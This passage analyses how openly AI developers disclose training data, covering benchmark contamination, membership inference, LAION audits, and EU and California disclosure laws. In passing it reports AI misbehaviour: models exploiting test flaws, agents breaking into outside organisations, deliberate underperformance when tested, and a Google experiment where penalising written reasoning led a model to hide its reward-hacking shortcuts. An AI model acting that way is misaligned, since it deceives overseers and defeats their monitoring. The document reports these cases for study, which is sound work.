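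Gemma's scores are a clearer sign that images complicate disclosure. Google published the number of training tokens for Gemma 1, 2 and 3, but Islam and Zaman gave only the first two the point for data size. The most likely reason is that Gemma 3, unlike the earlier models, was trained on both text and images, and Google gave a single total for both.

None of these counts, including Türkoğlu's, isolates multimodal reports. An audit of multimodal reports would need to score each modality separately, since a developer may describe its image data well and its audio data hardly at all.

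## What outsiders can check without training details

Low disclosure scores would matter less if outsiders could learn everything important by testing the finished model. Closed developers seem to favor judging models this way, since their documents contain hundreds of pages of test results and about a page on training.

### The case for testing

A test measures what a model does, which is what most users care about. A hospital can show a model a thousand scanned prescriptions and count the errors. Nobody can calculate that error rate from a description of the model's training, even one that includes the full data mixture, so fully open models such as Apertus 1.5 need testing too.

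Outside testers can also find faults before a model is released to the public. One of Anthropic's partners caught Claude Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment. The partner didn't need the training data to detect this.

The trouble is that a test covers only a sample of situations. Suppose a model fails at some task with probability p each time. The chance that a tester sees no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5 per cent gives a useful limit:

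$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports results from a new test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The improvement is clearly large, but readers need to know how many cases OpenAI ran to judge how close Astra's true rate is to zero. A perfect record over 100 trials, for example, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

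The result also applies only to situations like those in the test, which OpenAI based on an incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI also trained Astra on similar scenarios, the model may have learned to handle that kind of case without becoming more careful in general. Readers would need to know about the training to judge how likely that is.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The weapons chapter of Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive, but was less confident about its abilities and risks because he didn't know how it worked.

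### Test questions in the training data

A model can do well on a test because it met the questions during training. The effect of this train–test overlap on a score is simple to write down:

$$A = h\,s + (1-h)\,f$$

A model's published test score is an average of its score on questions that were in its training data and its score on fresh ones, weighted by the share of each in the test. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on questions from its training data and 60 per cent on fresh ones, and a fifth of the test was in its training data. Its published score will be 67 per cent, although a user with new questions should expect 60. Outsiders see only the 67, which a better model might also score with none of the test in its training data.

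A developer can check whether a model's score was helped by training on the test questions by searching the training data for them and scoring the matches separately, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Outsiders without the data can write new questions and see whether the score drops, but a drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. They can also keep a test private, but testing a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Neither method measures how much an older, public test overlaps with the training data.

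Overlap is harder to find in images than in text. An exact text search can find a copied exam question, but a photograph may appear in the training data cropped, resized or compressed. The search therefore has to look for similar images, and someone must decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. Even then, FineVision notes, a matching photograph doesn't prove that a question leaked.

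Some multimodal developers can't measure all of the overlap between their models' training data and the test sets. The Qwen team could search its own data for test pictures, but not the private images Google used to train the encoder that Qwen3-VL started from. The transparency index and Islam and Zaman's audit both found that developers who could do a full search seldom publish the results.

### One model, two scores

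The way testers run a model can affect the score as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Humans can solve all of the environments.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

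ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Adapted set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

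Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard set-up but made almost no difference with the adapted one. More effort also cost less in total, because the model finished the puzzles in fewer moves. Testers who used only one set-up would have reached quite different conclusions about whether to pay for more reasoning, depending on which one they chose.

The set-up also affects comparisons between companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8 per cent. With an adapted set-up, Gemini reaches 97.5 per cent. OpenAI's lead over Google is about 20 points on the standard set-up and 2.5 points when both use adapted ones.

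The standard score compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted score is closer to what a customer can get from a model with suitable software around it. ARC Prize could measure the difference without any training details. But the opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch post gives only the adapted score of 99.9 per cent and omits the standard score of 62.7 per cent.

### Guessing what was in the data

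Outsiders can also try to work out from a model's responses whether a particular item was in its training data, which is called membership inference. It relies on the idea that a model's predictions are more confident for material it was trained on. A tester might show the model a photograph, ask for a description, and look at the probability the model gave to each word. One method averages the probabilities of the least likely words, on the theory that fewer words will be very unlikely if the photograph was in the training data. Others measure how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next words.

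Each method gives every picture a score, s, and researchers usually judge the scores by a figure called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{member}} > s_{\text{non-member}})$$

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. Its accuracy can be measured by AUC, the chance that a random picture from the training data scores higher than a random picture from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Earlier researchers had reported AUCs of up to 0.82 on image-and-text models. Scores that high would make membership inference useful to anyone wondering whether a company had used their photographs.

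*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a serious flaw in the benchmark behind that result. In one half of the benchmark, the pictures from outside the training data were photographs collected after the model was trained. In the other half, they were images generated by DALL-E. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the older training photographs from the newer ones by appearance alone, without consulting the model under attack, and it scored 0.949. An attack could therefore score well in the same way, without detecting anything the model remembered.

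For a fairer test, Miyamoto and colleagues needed a model whose training images they knew. They couldn't use the popular LLaVA models, because these contain OpenAI's CLIP encoder and its private data. They built their own version with an OpenCLIP encoder trained on LAION, then picked 1,000 pictures from the data for each of three training stages and matched them with 1,000 similar pictures from elsewhere. They tried ten attacks on the result:

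| | Encoder training | Connector training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2.32 billion pairs | 558,000 pairs | 665,000 conversations |
| Source of outside pictures | COYO-700M, a web collection from about the same time | COYO-700M | Unused part of the same dataset |
| AUROC from appearance alone | 0.554 | 0.583 | 0.515 |
| AUROC of the attacks | 0.450–0.526 | 0.407–0.513 | 0.484–0.527 |

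No attack did much better than guessing. The 0.407 result probably reflects a difference in appearance between the two groups of pictures rather than the model's memory, because it comes from the stage where that difference was largest. Reversing that attack's answers might beat guessing, but probably only by picking up the same difference.

The results are even less encouraging for anyone who needs to avoid false accusations. When Miyamoto and colleagues allowed attacks to wrongly flag 5 per cent of the pictures that were not in the training data, the best attack caught 7.8 per cent of the pictures that were. If a photographer submitted 1,000 pictures, 100 of which were in the training data, that attack would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 45. A flagged picture would have only a 15 per cent chance of being in the training data, slightly higher than the 10 per cent chance for a picture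 picked at random.

The experiment tested one fairly small model with ordinary prompts. The attackers could see the model's output probabilities, which a closed service may not provide, but they didn't examine its weights, which a stronger attack might exploit. To check that the outside pictures weren't used in training, the team compared digital fingerprints that match only exact copies of a file. A resized copy of a training picture could therefore have been included in the outside group, making the attacks look less effective than they were.

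Miyamoto and colleagues say that all of their model's components were trained on public data, which is true of the images but not of the text. The language model, Vicuna, is a version of Llama 2, and Meta never published Llama 2's training text. This doesn't affect the image labels, but it shows how hard it is to find a useful model whose training data is fully known. Researchers need such models to test whether membership inference works at all.

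### What auditors found in LAION

Anyone can search a public dataset. Soon after LAION-400M, the first large LAION collection, was released in 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined it with a search tool that the dataset's creators had put online. Searches for ordinary words for women and nationalities returned pornography, and the researchers also found images of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes.

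They also found that CLIP's own biases were one reason filtering with it hadn't kept such material out. For an official portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP gave a higher match score to a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit than to one about an astronaut. In 2023 Birhane and other researchers compared LAION-400M with the 2.3-billion-pair English collection and found that the rate of hateful content in captions was about 12 per cent higher in the larger one. They could make this comparison because both sets of captions were public.

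The most serious finding came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, identified 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images among the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Because viewing or keeping such images is illegal, Thiel used LAION's own safety scores to pick out likely links, then had specialist services compare the pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints can't identify new images.

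Thiel found about one suspected entry in every 1.8 million. A random sample of 100,000 entries would very likely have contained none, so Thiel needed the complete list.

LAION took its collections offline that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations. But other people had already downloaded the old lists, and developers had used them to train models, including Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

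The audits also helped outsiders judge models from companies that had named LAION as a source. In 2022, for example, Google disclosed that it had trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M. It cited the dataset's known problems, including pornography and racist slurs, among its reasons for not releasing the model.

No outsider can run the same check on the training images for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 Pro. Their data may be cleaner than LAION's, since Google describes filtering out pornographic and illegal material, but outsiders can't verify how well the filter works. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute, because a model that only reads images can't reproduce the ones it was trained on, and a model that refuses to produce illegal images may still have been trained on thousands of them. LAION's volunteers took the blame for a problem that closed developers might also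 have, which gives other developers a reason to keep their data private.

A closed developer could reduce this problem without publishing its images. It could run the same fingerprint comparison on its own collection, or let a child-protection organisation do so, and publish the number of matches.

### A penalty applied by mistake

Other things besides private training data can hide the source of a problem. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

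If a model takes the same shortcut in two training attempts but mentions it in its reasoning in only one, a grader that can see the reasoning is more likely to deduct points from the attempt that mentions it. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the model can raise its score either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Google measured the effect on a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

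If hacking really increased by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46.

An outside tester who read only the finished model's reasoning would have found that it discussed shortcuts much less than before, and might have reported an improvement. A tester who also checked the solutions would have noticed that over a third of the shortcuts went unmentioned, but still wouldn't have known why. The model could have learned the habit from its pre-training text, or become skilled enough to take shortcuts without writing anything down.

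Google could narrow down the cause because it had records from throughout training and a similar run to compare. In that run, Google had already hidden the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, and it suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader is the remedy. A developer who blamed the pre-training text would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

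The experiment concerns written reasoning, and Google's small run may not be typical of full-size models. It does fit a wider concern at OpenAI. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that the ability to detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning may be fragile under different training procedures and data sources. The Information reported in September 2026 that an undisclosed design choice makes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to read. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes researchers' concern that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

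### What outside testers can see and publish

Outside assessors who test OpenAI's early models confidentially, and sometimes read the models' written reasoning, could find unstated shortcuts like those in Google's experiment. To trace the cause of these shortcuts, they would also need versions of the model from earlier in training and a description of how the grader worked.

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops at the company, and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could run technical safety assessments while it was training and evaluating its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that OpenAI was in talks with METR and with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had already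 investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

The announcement was less specific than Altman's promise. OpenAI named no partners, set no start date or terms of access, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. The plan's usefulness depends on those terms. Testers who can query an unfinished model every few weeks could notice when an undesirable behavior appears. If they can also see what OpenAI changed that week, they would have a good chance of finding out why. Unless they can publish without OpenAI's approval, readers won't know whether a reassuring report is complete.

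The plan concerns safety, so it may not help someone find out how much of an image benchmark was in the training data. Finding out requires searching the data, which a tester could do confidentially before publishing a single percentage for each benchmark. European regulators can demand some documents from developers, but private testers can see only what a company agrees to show them.

An evaluator's financial ties to a developer also affect how much weight its report deserves. In September, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the money for such work should come from pooled or government funds, but said neither exists yet.

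## Legal duties to describe training data

Most closed developers publish little about their training data unless the law requires it, and outsiders can't recover that information by testing the models. Since August 2025 the European Union has required companies that offer a general-purpose AI model there to publish a summary of its training data. California has had a similar law since January 2026. Companies that had published almost nothing have now issued documents under these laws, though most of the documents are vague.

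### What the European form requires

The European duty to summarize training data comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act. It covers both closed and open-weight models, and every stage of training from pre-training to fine-tuning. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights.

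Companies must use an official form, which the Commission published in July 2025. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), officials explain that they tried to balance those rights against trade secrets. They therefore left out the exact data mixture on purpose. Developers give the size of each kind of data by ticking one of three boxes:

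| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are wide. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, but both would fall in the top band for text. A speech model trained on 20,000 hours of recordings would fall in the same band as one trained on 900,000. Sound from a video counts as video, so the audio band can also understate how much speech a model was trained on.

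The rest of the form is mostly about sources, and the amount of detail depends on the type. Developers must name and link to any large public dataset, which means one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data for its modality:

$$\frac{s_d}{\sum_k s_k} > 0.03$$

Here s is the size of a dataset after filtering, and the sum covers all public datasets of that modality. At most 33 datasets can pass this test for any one modality, which keeps the list short. But a developer that used a billion images from LAION could leave a public collection of 20 million medical scans unnamed, because the scans would be only about 2 per cent of the total.

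For licensed data, the developer only has to disclose that it has licences and which modalities they cover, since the rights holders already know about their own contracts. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. For pages it crawled itself, it must name its crawlers and list the 10 per cent of domains from which it took the most content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

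Developers must also disclose whether they trained on users' conversations or on data from their other products, and which AI models generated synthetic training data. But they don't have to report models that only cleaned or enriched existing data, and the Commission gives text descriptions of images as an example. The developer of an image model can therefore have another model rewrite millions of captions without naming it, even though the other model's mistakes may pass into the new one.

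The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and a new model's summary must be public by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released there before the duty took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

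### Google's answers for Gemma 4

Google released the Gemma 4 family in April 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the family is dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began. The document follows the official form field by field, so readers can see where the answers fall short.

The form calls for a list of large public datasets, but Google names none. It describes its datasets as covering "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", in many languages and types of media. It gives almost the same answer in the field for the most relevant domain names, along with links to general information about its crawlers. A photographer who runs her own website can't find out from these answers whether Google copied her pictures for Gemma 4, or whether the photo-sharing site where she posts them was a major source.

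Other answers in the summary are informative. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes its training data in one sentence, which lists web documents, code, images and audio, and the summary adds video. Google discloses that it used its Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data, and that it obtained private datasets on subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning. It also writes that it uses data from its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", to train AI models. That answer is about Google's models in general, so Gemini users can't learn from it how much of their material went into Gemma 4 or whether it included their photographs.

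The dates are not quite consistent. The form requires the latest date on which the developer obtained training data, and Google gives Gemma 4's knowledge cut-off, January 2025. Google released the first Gemini 3 model in November 2025, so anything the released Gemini 3 models generated must be more recent than the cut-off.

The summary makes a small difference on the ten-item checklist. It adds a size band for each modality (item 3) and a few facts about sources (item 4), including one named family of models. The data mixture (item 5) is still missing. The European form has no fields for the other information missing from Gemma 4's technical report, such as training time and train–test overlap.

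Google had already volunteered much of this wording. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* contains the company's 2025 answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The answer about how Google acquires data describes the pre-training data in almost the same words as the Gemma 4 summary, as a "large-scale, diverse collection" of many kinds of material. The index's researchers did not award a point for this answer.

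### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades every summary it can find. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method, which uses 242 checks, including 54 on general information and 46 on crawled data. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, based on how clear, complete, consistent and correct its information is, and another for usefulness, based on how easily people can obtain, understand and act on it.

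According to AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), Google's summary scored 60 per cent for transparency and 54 per cent for usefulness in August, a C for each. The section on public datasets scored 7 per cent and zero. These are some of the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* at the start of December, by which time the transparency grade for Gemma 4 had risen to C+:

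| Developer | Models | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Bria AI | FIBO (image generator) | B+ | A+ |
| Google | Gemma 4, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT Images 2.0 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.5 (video generator) | C | D+ |
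| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Pro (image generator) | C | D |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Apertus 1.5's developers name every dataset, so a reader worried about one source can look it up and often download it. Google's summary for the same kind of model lists no datasets by name. Apertus's developers had less to withhold because they had decided from the start to use data they could disclose. FIBO's grades are better evidence that openness isn't limited to public institutions, since its developer, Bria AI, is a company with competitors.

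Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, only 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness. Most of those came from small companies and research groups. The only one from a large software company was Adobe's, for its Firefly image generator.

The grades measure more than how much a developer discloses. OpenAI names Common Crawl in its summary for GPT-6 Astra and Google names no dataset in its summary for Gemma 4, but Google's summary has the higher grade for usefulness. The lab that assigned the grades also gave Gemma 4's section on private data 45 per cent for completeness and full marks for usefulness. Someone looking for a particular fact should read the summary instead of relying on its grade.

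### How the number rose from five to eighty

Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Open Future had already complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's third generation of models had reached the European market without a meaningful summary. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission couldn't enforce the rule. They also pointed out that small teams had managed to fill in the form.

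By early December the lab had found 80. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, almost eight months after the model's release and a month before fines became possible. The timing suggests companies responded much more to the threat of enforcement than to the duty itself.

The law also reached companies that had disclosed little under voluntary schemes. Midjourney, which earned no points for data or compute in the 2025 transparency index, has now published a summary for its image and video models, though the lab gives it a D and a D+. DeepSeek and ByteDance have also published summaries. Even a poor summary gives rights holders a dated statement on a fixed set of questions, and regulators can hold the company to it.

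### Models without a summary

The lab found no summary for 46 models that it believes need one. Many of them generate or edit pictures and video, where copyright disputes are especially common. These include Google's Veo 3.1, Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini Omni, OpenAI's Sora 2, and several versions of FLUX.2 from the German company Black Forest Labs. Google accounts for 14 of the 46.

The list includes four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models, even though IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. It also includes Bria's FIBO 1.5, although Bria's summary for the original FIBO is among the best. A company that answers researchers' questions fully may still neglect a legal form, or publish it somewhere the lab hasn't looked. The lab reports that finding the documents was its biggest difficulty, because developers put them in different places.

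The list is also the lab's preliminary judgement, and developers could dispute parts of it. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical for each, so a company might argue that an existing summary covers a smaller or newer version. Writer launched Palmyra X5 in April 2025, so it appears to have until August 2027 to publish a summary for that model. None of the large developers seems to have replied publicly to the grades or the list.

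### The first requests from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, received additional questions. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

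European Commission officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules, according to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a Euractiv article that draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. They also contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright. They asked some of the most advanced developers about security, including how they prevent the theft of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them.

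If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company can then be fined if it fails to answer that too. Officials may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but they won't search the training data for individual works, so the photographer would still have to pursue her own claim. The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

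Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not the rules on training data.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires similar disclosures but sets no standard form. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers of generative AI must post a "high-level" summary on their websites before they release a system to Californians. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points, which developers can give as a range. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material,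 personal information or synthetic data, and when they collected it.

Some of California's requirements are stricter than those of the European form. A Californian summary must cover the sources or owners of datasets, with no 3 per cent threshold, and must address whether the developer bought or licensed them. Companies have again responded with categories. OpenAI published a single disclosure for its systems, which lists public material, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and says that the company began collecting data in about 2018. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. Because the disclosure describes the sources for OpenAI's systems as a group, an illustrator couldn't tell whether their work was used for ChatGPT's image generator either.

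The law has no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition. A court would then have to decide how much detail "high-level" requires.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, which Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes, the company argues that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public" and that the law destroys trade secrets. It also argues that the state is compelling it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague. xAI has nonetheless published a disclosure, in broad categories much like OpenAI's.

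On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found that the company hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which American courts protect less than other speech.

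xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November. The judges must choose how closely to examine the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the possibilities. Under "strict scrutiny", xAI's preference, California would need a compelling reason for the law and would have to show that it goes no further than necessary. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California wants the most lenient one, on the grounds that shoppers need accurate facts about products.

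The case is harder to judge because the summaries are vague. If a few broad categories satisfy the law, xAI loses very little by complying, but the public learns little of use. If California can demand the names of datasets, the summaries become much more useful, and xAI's trade-secret argument becomes stronger. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer how far the state's power to demand information would extend. In the appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Yet the company has published a European summary for Grok 4.5, which the AI Accountability Lab grades C for usefulness, higher than any of OpenAI's.

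The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so xAI could lose it and still win the case. A broad ruling for xAI could weaken other American laws that require companies to publish information. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises one of the briefs supporting California, which argues that courts should review such laws leniently when the required disclosures give the public accurate facts about products. States cannot rely on federal support, since the Justice Department has joined xAI in a separate challenge to Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

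### California's frontier law

California's other transparency law, SB 53, is about catastrophic risk. It also took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing severe risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may black out trade secrets. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

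SB 53 fits what the large companies were already publishing. The long system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had chapters on dangerous capabilities and outside testing. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed and released a compliance plan in December 2025. SB 53 doesn't require any description of training data, so a company can comply with a card that has one sentence on the subject. If a developer acknowledges that a model falls under SB 53, readers know that its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but not how many more.

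xAI's lawsuit doesn't challenge SB 53. The lawyers and campaigners whom Transformer interviewed fear that a broad First Amendment ruling would endanger it anyway, together with similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### What officials can see and the public can't

The public summary is a small part of what European law requires developers to write down. They must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, with an exemption for some open-source models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, notes that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, and it goes well beyond the public form:

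| Checklist item | EU public summary | EU documentation for officials | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameter count | No | Yes | No |
| 2. How images, audio and video enter | No | Architecture and input formats | No |
| 3. Data per modality | Three bands | Number of data points | Number of data points, as a range |
| 4. Named data sources | Large public datasets and main domains | Type and origin of data | Sources or owners |
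| 5. Data mixture | No | Not expressly | No |
| 6. Training stages and settings | No | Training methods | No |
| 7. Training compute | No | Yes | No |
| 8. Ablations | No | Reasons for key design choices | No |
| 9. Evaluation setup and overlap | No | Evaluations, for the most capable models | No |
| 10. Weights, code and data | No | No | No |

Under the eighth item, European law requires developers to record the reasons for their main design choices, but only officials can read that record. Apple published such reasons for MM1, but most companies leave them out of their reports. Orr argues that a list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer chose them, and that people need the reasons to challenge a decision. By that standard, the law requires the right information, but most of the people who could use it can't see it.

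Disclosing information only to regulators has advantages. Google's objection to publishing its training compute is much weaker if only regulators see the number. Officials can also compare a company's public summary with its internal records, which outside researchers can't do. But a university group can't use information held by regulators in Brussels to repeat an experiment, and a hospital can't use it to choose a model. Even officials may receive an incomplete picture. Martino Lena warns that they still depend partly on companies' definitions of what is safe and when testing can stop, and proposes requiring developers to fill in a public list of these choices.

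The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on "disclosing information behind closed doors", which can't create public trust on its own. The group reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations. It studied what happens after a model's release, so its findings are about subjects such as misuse and effects on jobs. For example, it found that companies report child sexual abuse material but that nobody outside knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

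American policy is moving in the same direction, though through voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

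Neither the European form nor the Californian law requires a company to search its training data for benchmark pictures or known abuse images, but an auditor with access to the data could do so. Each company must have an auditor by its deadline. Whether the public learns anything about the training data will depend on what the company lets the auditor examine and publish.
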